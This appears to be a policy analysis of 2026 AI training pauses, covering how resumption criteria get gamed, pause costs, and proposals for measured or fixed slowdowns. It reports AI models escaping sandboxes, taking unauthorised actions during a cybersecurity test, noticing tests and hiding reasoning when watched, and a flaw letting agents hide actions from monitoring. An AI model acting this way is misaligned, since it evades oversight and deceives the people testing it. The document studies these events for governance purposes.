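**The developer relaxes its criteria to meet a date.** Suppose the monitoring catches only 88 of 100 staged break-ins, and the company has promised a new model in three weeks. Somebody suggests that eight of the twelve missed break-ins were unrealistic and should not count. The monitoring has now caught 88 out of 92, which is more than 95%, so training can resume. The objection to those eight might be right, but nobody would have looked for unrealistic break-ins among the 88 that were caught. A better rule is to replace the disputed break-ins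 and rerun the whole set, with someone outside the training team approving any change and keeping the old criteria on record.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI avoided this problem in August. OpenAI said the large run needed more evidence of alignment, but didn't say what score would be enough. It restarted the run ten days later. The new requirements may well have been strict, but without published criteria, readers have to take the company's word that the evidence met them.

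**Work continues under another name.** Engineers can describe further training of a paused model as an experiment, an evaluation or a safety study, sometimes accurately. The pause may also be too narrow to cover some work. OpenAI's two-week RL pause covered models intended for deployment, so it didn't cover the research model behind the July break-in. OpenAI restricted research jobs separately, but a developer that paused only its future products would have left that model running.

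A model's name is an unreliable guide to what training has stopped. OpenAI said openly that it hoped to give the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra more RL and turn it into later GPT-6 models. This may be a sensible way to fix the faults, but a rule against training "GPT-6.1 Astra" would then have little effect. The resumption criteria should apply to the paused checkpoint and every model trained from it, and the total computation used for exceptions should be limited. A central register of jobs, like the one in Control Room, would make such a rule much easier to enforce.

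**The developer tests its safeguards only against the old model.** OpenAI's replay of the July incident is useful, but the recorded agents could not respond to the new monitoring. A newer model might work faster, hide its purpose better or take a different route. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, so success on recordings of older models probably overstates how well the monitoring would work on Astra. OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack its own isolation, which provides better evidence.

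Repairing only the fault that caused the last incident is also dangerous. Mowshowitz argued in July that learning from failures can work if developers use them to find the underlying problem, but that a developer that keeps patching symptoms is sitting on a time bomb. The September escape partly fits this warning. It came through a different gap after weeks of work on isolation, although this time monitoring detected it quickly.

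Nobody outside the company has to check the evidence. The US guidance recommends independent auditors, but it is voluntary, and it lets training resume once senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. This leaves the decision with the people who have the most to gain from restarting. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case, and OpenAI has since agreed to let in outside evaluators.

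David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that rules and laws would not be enough without a change in the companies' culture. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* similarly concludes that people determined to get around a set of rules will manage it. This is a reason to give auditors the original criteria, the failed tests and the dissenting report as well as the finished safety case. A company can still game its rules, but doing so is harder when auditors can compare what it promised at the start of the pause with what it accepted at the end.

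## How long pauses last and what they cost

The 2026 pauses and delays of known length lasted from 11 days to about four months. Idle computers were probably a small part of the cost. A developer can lose much more because its next model reaches customers later while competitors keep working.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Several stops overlapped, and the companies gave few exact dates.

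| Developer and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public | About four months | Amodei |
| Anthropic, July to August | Higher-risk RL environments and certain cybersecurity tests | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Several weeks for the training | Anthropic |
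| OpenAI, August | Some Astra work, RL for its latest models and its largest planned RL run | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results | Two weeks for RL; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A research model's escape on 20 September | 11 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, from September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | No end date | OpenAI |
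| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Precaution | At least six weeks | Amodei and the company's stock-market prospectus |
| Anthropic, announced in November | General release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | Misuse detection not good enough; more testing needed | No end date | Amodei |

Four of the rows describe stops in training. Two followed incidents and one was a precaution. Only OpenAI's August pauses involved a capability result, and an incident helped cause them too. Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, not its training, because of what the model could do. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result about the model's behavior, not its capabilities.

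Amodei says no incident caused the pretraining delay. But Anthropic adopted its higher standard after a summer of incidents at both companies, and these probably influenced what it considered safe enough.

Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model initially believed it was in a simulation, and continued to believe this after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Like OpenAI, Anthropic identified its RL environments as a source of such behaviour, which helps explain why it stopped some training as well as some tests. Anthropic has since built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It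 also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

OpenAI's September pause was shorter but broader. The company resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day the research model escaped. OpenAI announced the pause five days later, hours after disclosing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal government websites, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. The start date suggests that the pause was a response to the escape rather than to those incidents.

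During the 11 days, the teams of AI agents that OpenAI uses to test its isolation by attacking it found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool common in web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it repaired the flaws and then resumed training. It did not resume training the model that had escaped, and TechSpot reports that it planned a fresh run with additional alignment work. The delay for that model was longer than 11 days, and OpenAI lost at least some of the work it had put into the abandoned run.

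The public learned of the resumption on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

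Outsiders have even less evidence about the length of Anthropic's pretraining delay. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The legal risk is good evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show how soon the run would otherwise have started.

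The table leaves out delays at Google, Meta and xAI that were reportedly caused by disappointing performance or infrastructure problems. Stronger safeguards would not end these delays, because the developer is waiting for a better model or more computers. Outsiders may find it hard to tell such a delay from a safety pause, especially if the developer publishes neither the trigger nor the conditions for resuming.

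### Compute, staff and later revenue

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each and leaves them all idle for two weeks. It pays

$$100{,}000 \times \$2 \times 24 \times 14 \approx \$67\ \text{million}$$

for nothing. A developer that owns its processors saves some electricity by switching them off, but they still lose value as they age.

Few developers would leave them all idle. They can use the processors to serve customers, run smaller experiments, or test the new safeguards. If a share r of the processors moves to other work, and that work is worth a fraction v of the training it replaces, the loss falls to

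$$\text{loss} = \text{idle cost} \times (1 - r\,v)$$

For example, if 80% of the processors move to work worth three-quarters as much, the developer loses 40% of the idle cost:

| Length of pause | All processors idle | 80% redirected |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $53 million | $21 million |
| 2 weeks | $67 million | $27 million |
| 6 weeks | $202 million | $81 million |

How much computing power a developer can redirect during a pause depends on what work it has stopped. Anthropic delayed one pretraining run, so it could still do smaller research projects, train existing models further and serve customers. OpenAI's September pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which probably left fewer good uses for the spare processors. A narrow pause is therefore less disruptive, because it stops less work and leaves more for the spare processors to do.

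A cheaper pause is also worthwhile on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a $200 million pause was worthwhile if there was more than a 10% chance that the model was beyond its safeguards. If redirecting the processors cut the cost to $80 million, a chance above 4% would be enough.

**Staff** cost less than processors, at least directly. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It had already moved dozens from the same teams indefinitely. If 100 engineers each cost $1 million a year, six weeks of their time costs about $12 million. But they would otherwise have been improving the next model, and the absence of any who don't return to their old teams will slow that work long after the pause ends.

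**Delayed revenue** can be the largest cost. Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $500 million of profit a month until a competitor overtook it on a fixed date. Starting sales six weeks late would then cost about $690 million, more than three times the cost of leaving every processor idle. If the developer made up two of the six weeks, the loss would fall to about $460 million. If the competitor was also delayed by six weeks, the developer would mostly receive the same profit later, which costs far less.

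Some delays and expenses continue after training resumes. OpenAI says its requirements for safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment slow its releases, and monitoring adds computing costs to every later RL run. OpenAI also expects to pause again as AI develops and new problems emerge.

A developer that pauses may offset part of its lost profit by attracting recruits. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but worries that candidates may cite a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would lead the other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. A few good hires would not replace hundreds of millions of dollars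 in lost profit, though they might matter a lot to a company competing for a small number of researchers.

### How much of a lead six weeks is

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is reasonable as arithmetic, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers.

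If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, a developer running six weeks late will have models that can complete tasks about 79% as long as they could have without the delay. After an 11-day delay, the figure is about 94%. These estimates assume that the whole delay carries through to the finished model. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the pause, which should recover some of the time. That research can't replace a large pretraining run, but it may produce better methods that make the run more productive.

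Competitors also stopped for part of the year. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, or about three and a half weeks in total. Subtracting this from Anthropic's six weeks gives a net delay of only about two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI, but the delays aren't equivalent. The companies stopped different stages of training, and RL on an existing model can sometimes produce a better product sooner than a new pretraining run. Still, a pause clearly puts a company at less of a disadvantage when competitors also pause, whether or not they planned to match it.

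Google kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. This shows how close the competition is, but not how much the delay hurt Anthropic, since Google had probably trained most of these models before the delay began.

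Anthropic kept releasing models too. Rojas lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Customers could get new Claude models that autumn, even while the company held back the general release of others. The pretraining delay won't affect customers until the next generation would have been ready, so nobody can yet measure its effect on sales.

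The longer delay to Mythos may have set Anthropic back further. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June. A developer that delays a release loses sales while competitors catch up, but it can still learn from the model and, if it considers internal use safe, use it for further research. A developer that delays pretraining doesn't have the new model, so it probably loses more of its technical lead with each week of delay.

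OpenAI gives a similar account of its September pause in *People must remain in control of the future*, saying it stopped "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards. Neither company has published an estimate of the cost in dollars or lost sales. Both have a reason to emphasise the cost, because they are arguing for rules that would bind their competitors. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision.

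### What investors did

Anthropic told investors about the delay before it told the public in Amodei's essay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote in its 26 October prospectus for potential shareholders that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The warning shows that Anthropic thought these effects were possible, but companies list many risks in a prospectus, and Anthropic didn't estimate how large these effects would be.

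Despite the warning, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering, the largest on record, and the shares began trading on 19 November, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. On 30 November, when Amodei published his essay, the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45.

At least part of the rise may have come from index funds buying the shares, rather than from investors rewarding caution. MSCI, a company that compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, so that part of the essay should have had little effect on the price.

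Tech Trenches admits that it can't separate the essay's effect from the index purchases, but still concludes that the market did not see six weeks as a cost. That goes too far, because heavy buying by index funds could have hidden a small fall caused by the delay. A safer conclusion is that a disclosed delay of about six weeks did not stop investors from investing a very large amount in Anthropic. They might react differently to a delay of six months, or to one that let a competitor take its customers.

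### What determines the length

A pause lasts until the safeguards are ready, so its length depends on how much work remains when training stops. Let B be the time needed to build the missing safeguards, V the time needed to test and repair them, and W the warning time, meaning the time between the alarm that starts this work and the point at which training has to stop. The length of the pause is then

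$$P = \max(0,\; B + V - W)$$

In an invented example, a developer that has prepared nothing needs eight weeks to build its safeguards and three to test them. If it had built most of them before training, it would need only two more weeks of building. The last column uses the earlier figure for 100,000 idle processors, about $34 million a week:

| Preparation and warning | Build (B) | Test (V) | Warning (W) | Pause (P) | Idle cost |
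|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared, no warning | 8 weeks | 3 weeks | 0 weeks | 11 weeks | $370 million |
| Nothing prepared, four weeks' warning | 8 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | $235 million |
| Mostly prepared, no warning | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 0 weeks | 5 weeks | $168 million |
| Mostly prepared, four weeks' warning | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week | $34 million |

Building safeguards can take a long time, particularly for model weights. Nolan reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. In November, its security still fell short of the standard it had recently set for the next generation of models. If Anthropic had set that standard in the spring, it might have met it by November and needed no delay, but it would have had to forecast then how capable the next generation would be.

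A pause lasts longer when testing reveals flaws that require repairs and another round of tests. If each round of tests and repairs takes two weeks, and each has a 50% chance of revealing such a flaw, the developer will need two rounds on average, or four weeks. It can't know in advance whether it will finish in two weeks or need eight. A developer that promises a restart date before testing is therefore promising either that the tests will go well or that it will restart even if they don't.

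The warning time depends on where the developer sets its alarms and how fast the model improves. Suppose the developer tests continuously, starts building at an eighth of the dangerous level and stops training at a quarter, as in the discussion of safety margins. It then has one doubling of ability to finish the work. If ability doubles every four months, it has about 17 weeks. The work takes 11 weeks even with nothing prepared, so it never has to pause. If ability doubles every two months, it has less than nine weeks and must pause for more than two weeks. Infrequent tests shorten the warning further.

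An incident may leave no warning time. OpenAI stopped in September after its model escaped, so W was effectively zero. The pause may still have lasted only 11 days because OpenAI had spent August building new monitoring and isolation, and mainly had to repair and test them. It may also have been short because the company set its requirements too low. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing OpenAI's criteria for restarting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in early September that the companies' pauses were a good first step, but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

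Preparation is worth paying for even if a pause is unlikely. In the example with no warning, early work shortens the pause from 11 weeks to five and saves about $200 million in idle processors. If there is a 30% chance of needing a pause, the expected saving is $60 million, before counting lost sales or lead. The developer has to do most of this work eventually, so starting early adds little cost unless the safeguards turn out to be unsuitable. Engineers can build monitors and isolate the network before training starts, but they can't test these safeguards against the model's abilities, or find out whether it will behave well, until the model exists.

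## Measured triggers compared with fixed slowdowns

A developer or a government can tie a pause to a test result or set its length in advance. The choice depends largely on how much people trust the tests and the companies that run them. Some proposals from late 2026 rely entirely on measurement, while others combine a measured trigger with a fixed wait.

### The case for measured triggers

A pause that depends on a test result delays only the models that need it. Suppose a developer trains ten models over several years, and one of them is too capable for its safeguards. If every model has to wait 90 days, the delays add up to almost 130 weeks. If only the dangerous model has to wait, and its safeguards take eight weeks, the total is eight weeks plus any time lost to false alarms.

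In February 2025, Amodei postponed the imminent release of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after members of the company's safety team warned that it might help someone make biological weapons. He did so even though competitors were moving quickly and he was closing an investment round. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The delay affected a release rather than training, but the same reasoning applies. A fixed six-month wait would have held back an acceptable model for another 25 weeks.

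A measured pause also starts when engineers have a checkpoint and know which of its abilities their safeguards can't handle, so they can test new safeguards against it. They resume training when the safeguards work, whereas a fixed pause ends on its scheduled date even if the safeguards still fail.

Developers also have more reason to prepare under a measured trigger. In the earlier example with no warning, early work on safeguards shortened the pause from 11 weeks to five. If the law imposed an eight-week wait on everyone, the developer would lose eight weeks whether it had prepared or not.

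### The case for fixed periods

The best-known request for a fixed pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

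No major developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but the company kept working on GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Anthropic published its first promise to pause based on tests three days before the six months would have ended.

This history is weak evidence against fixed pauses, since nobody tried one. But it shows that a fixed date does little to bind developers without a law or an agreement between competitors. The same is true of test-based promises, as Anthropic's withdrawal showed. The letter's pause would also have required measurement, because somebody would have had to decide which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4", and the letter gave no method for doing so.

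The main argument for a fixed period is that it still applies when the tests are wrong. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A low score from such a model would end a measured pause or prevent one from starting, but it would not shorten a fixed 90-day wait.

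Some of the necessary measurements don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed set of US rules because its most important requirements depend on evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors that nobody has developed. It predicts that developing them will take years. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

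Developers also write and grade most of their own tests. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could define a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic has done several times.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends such revisions by comparing early if-then commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases with known faults and then improves. Waiting for mature methods could take decades, so he would rather critics checked how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. This is a good argument for revising a threshold between training runs, but not for raising one after a model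 has crossed it. A fixed period makes that harder to do unnoticed.

A date is also easier to verify. To check a 90-day wait, an auditor needs to know when training ended and when staff first used the model for the restricted work. To check a measured trigger, the auditor needs the forecast, the checkpoint, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the records of failed runs. But the auditor has to see the company's records in either case. Readers of Amodei's essay could not check the dates of the pretraining delay or rerun Anthropic's tests.

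### Stopping until far more is understood

Some people consider both methods inadequate for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the only plan he knows of that avoids handing control to AI, without being at least as bad in some other way, is not to build superintelligence. He thinks the companies have no real plan beyond gradually improving their current alignment and monitoring methods and hoping for the best. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whom Mowshowitz discusses, believes that people can keep control by using AI to monitor AI, but his approach also requires a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

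The argument for a full stop starts from the claim that if a superintelligent system escapes control, its developers may not be able to repair the damage and try again. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't put an upper bound on what such a system can do. Nobody knows what other evidence would show that it was safe. If this is right, a 90-day wait will end long before anyone finds out, and no test could justify ending a measured pause. Advocates of a full stop therefore envision a halt lasting years or decades, with governments tracking the chips needed for training.

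A stop would be less disruptive than it may sound. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models, which businesses and researchers are far from making the most of.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves those states out, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everyone. He also says Amodei doesn't explain in the essay why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or why it would notice in time if it couldn't.

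Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, argues that people who accept that AI might kill everyone but reject any restraint effectively have a plan to die in the scenarios where survival requires slowing down. But he also thinks a stop could do harm. A complete shutdown could halt the alignment research it was meant to allow time for. Enforcing one worldwide could give a few people a dangerous amount of power. Unused advances could also build up during the stop and then reach an unprepared society all at once. He wants governments to start building the means to slow AI, so that they can use them if the evidence gets worse.

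The case for a full stop is more convincing for superintelligence than for current models. Developers can name many of the harms that a model like Astra might cause and test safeguards against them. However, nobody can say exactly where the line between the two is, so people who accept the case for stopping before superintelligence still need a limit at which to stop.

### Pachocki's limits

OpenAI's chief scientist proposes such a limit in his November essay on perplexity. Developers would commit not to train past a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had improved by a specific amount. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's step-by-step reasoning. The industry would then set another limit and another milestone.

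Measurements determine when this pause starts and ends. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a date. Developers therefore have nothing to comply with yet.

He considers this urgent because AI might soon find better ways to pretrain models. When OpenAI gave open mathematical problems to a strong enough model, the model began solving one after another. He thinks a similar run of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that monitoring and alignment probably won't improve fast enough to keep up. A limit on perplexity would catch such advances because they would lower the loss, while a limit on computation would miss them because a developer could train a much stronger model with the same processors.

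A limit on pretraining loss wouldn't catch progress from reinforcement learning. A developer could stop pretraining just above the limit and spend a year teaching the model to reason and use tools, so the "other measurements" would have to cover those abilities. The proposal could also turn into an indefinite stop. If the industry set the limit at a loss of 0.70 and nobody invented a better monitor for five years, every developer that kept the agreement would be stuck there that whole time. Supporters of a full stop would welcome this, but companies might respond by agreeing on an easier milestone.

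On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted much of the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. They think the first criteria should concern whether people can monitor the models, because this has become harder as models have improved.

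They also propose limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. The main missing detail is a scale for comparing people and AI. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, but a model that predicts code better than any programmer may still be worse than people at running a software project.

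### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's essay, published a few hours earlier, proposes five principles for US legislation. The fourth is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build the next generation of AI. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it to develop its successor, which would give staff time to study the model. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

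An invented example shows how the wait would work. Suppose a developer needs eight months to build its next model, and each model doubles the speed of research once staff use it. If they use each one immediately, the next models take four months, two months, one month and so on, and every later generation arrives within 16 months of the start. With a waiting period, the researchers have to keep using older models until the newest one is available:

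| Waiting period | Second model finished | Fourth model finished | Sixth model finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 15.8 |
| Half a month | Month 12.3 | Month 15.8 | Month 17 |
| Three months | Month 13.5 | Month 19 | Month 21.5 |

Anthropic's 14-day trial period is close to the second row. It makes almost no difference while each generation takes months, but matters more as generations get shorter. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

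The three-month wait delays the sixth model by almost six months, but it doesn't guarantee three months between models. The fifth and sixth are only a month apart, because the researchers build the sixth with help from the third. Staff would then have to study three models in their waiting periods at once. An agency that could lengthen the wait might prevent this, though it would need to measure the rate of progress to know when to do so. Real research would probably speed up less than in the example, since it also needs experiments and processors.

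The waiting period restricts only one use of a model. It doesn't stop the training that produced the model, protect the weights from theft or prevent misuse by customers. Amodei's fifth principle would cover some of this by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that the first principle would require a risk assessment before each new round of training and before internal use, and that the second would let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous.

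| Proposal | What starts the restriction | What ends it | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | An agreement or a government order | At least six months pass | Which systems are more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Pachocki's limits | A model reaches a common limit | Monitoring reaches a milestone | Perplexity, other abilities and the quality of monitoring |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | A model reaches a capability threshold | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient | Abilities and safeguards |
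| Amodei's waiting period | Training of a frontier-advancing model ends | 60 to 90 days pass, or more if an agency extends the wait | Whether the model advances the frontier |
| Anthropic's trial | The same | 14 days pass | The same |
| Amodei's power to block runs | A model reaches a capability threshold | Safety and security catch up | Abilities and safeguards |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the company follows its 14-day rule. Anthropic also decides which research is exempt as safety work. That line is hard to draw, even for honest staff. A model that looks for faults in Anthropic's training software is doing security work, but its repairs may also speed up the next training run.

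### When one developer stops and the others continue

Suppose a careful developer is two months ahead of a rival with weaker safeguards and pauses for three months. The rival will build the dangerous model first, two months later than the careful developer would have. The pause makes the world safer for those two months. Carlsmith calls using up an advantage this way "burning a lead", and it works only as long as the lead lasts.

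This worry led employees of the leading companies to sign a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", in the summer of 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories said competitive pressure prevented any single company from slowing down alone. More than 1,300 employees had signed by the time Fist and Khan discussed the petition in *Should we pace AI self improvement*.

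In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush even though both would prefer to go slowly. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may not be like this. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your side rushes and builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if the rival does, and a 10% chance if neither side rushes. To turn this into a calculation, suppose that your side values a surviving world at 100 if it is in charge, 50 if the rival is, and 75 if they share control:

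| What happens | Chance of survival | Value if people survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your side builds it first | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| The rival builds it first | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| Neither rushes | 90% | 75 | 67.5 |

If the rival is certain to rush, your side should rush too, because 50 is better than 20. If the rival goes slowly, your side should also go slowly, because 67.5 is better than 50. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side wants to break an agreement that the other keeps. Verification is therefore very important, since each side needs to know what the other is doing.

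The result depends on how risky each side thinks rushing is. A side that put the risk at only 20% would value winning at 80 and rush whether or not the other side did. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone who doesn't believe in the danger may refuse to slow down whatever anyone else does.

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to stop together in response to a test. It has five steps:

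1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, meaning that it proves too dangerous, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

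The pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use, which would be impossible if anyone could download the weights. In the weakest version of the scheme, only public pressure would hold developers to it. In stronger versions, they would sign an agreement, hire the same auditor to test all their models, or be required by law to test and pause. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

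The scheme could catch abilities that one developer's tests miss. If two companies build similar models, and each company's tests independently miss a dangerous ability 40% of the time, both will miss it only 16% of the time. But a false alarm at any developer would also stop all the others. With five developers and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of this happening is 23%. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold, but they don't say what it should be, or how similar another model must be before its developer has to stop.

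OpenAI's Astra announcement in August 2026 came close to the second step and could have served as the notice in the third. Under this scheme, Anthropic would then have paused its similar models and shown that it met the conditions for resuming. Instead, Anthropic announced that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. That may have been true, but under the scheme someone would have checked whether the safeguards were sufficient.

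### What embedded evaluators could check

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently. The evaluators would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions similar to those of the internal risk teams, according to Infobae's *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that they would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished models.

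To check compliance with a fixed wait, an evaluator could look up when training ended and search the job records for uses of the new model. Exempt projects would need more attention. If a "security" project used a tenth of the company's processors and mostly produced faster training code, the evaluator could question the label.

For a measured pause, the evaluator could check that the developer recorded its forecast before the test, that it used the best available tools, and that nobody quietly relaxed the criteria for resuming. An evaluator present during the run could also report a test result when the developer hoped to rerun the test until the result improved. But even full access would not reveal an ability that neither the evaluator nor the developer had thought to test for.

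The evaluators need to be independent and have enough access. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given them less access than it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. The industry also relies heavily on METR, which ChinaTalk says has a "monopoly on trust". If METR made a mistake or fell out with a developer, few other organisations could take its place.

### China, antitrust law and regulatory capture

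The usual objection to any slowdown is that China would catch up. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear this, particularly as Chinese models with downloadable weights close the gap. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Amodei answers that a lead of six to twelve months leaves room for reasonable precautions, especially if the United States also restricts exports of advanced chips and prevents the theft of models. In the invented example, a three-month wait delayed the sixth model by almost six months. That is nearly the whole lead at the lower estimate, so repeated delays could use it up. A pause set off by a measured trigger to protect weights is easier to defend, because a Chinese group would gain more from stealing the weights than from a few weeks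 of American delay. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is longer than Amodei estimates.

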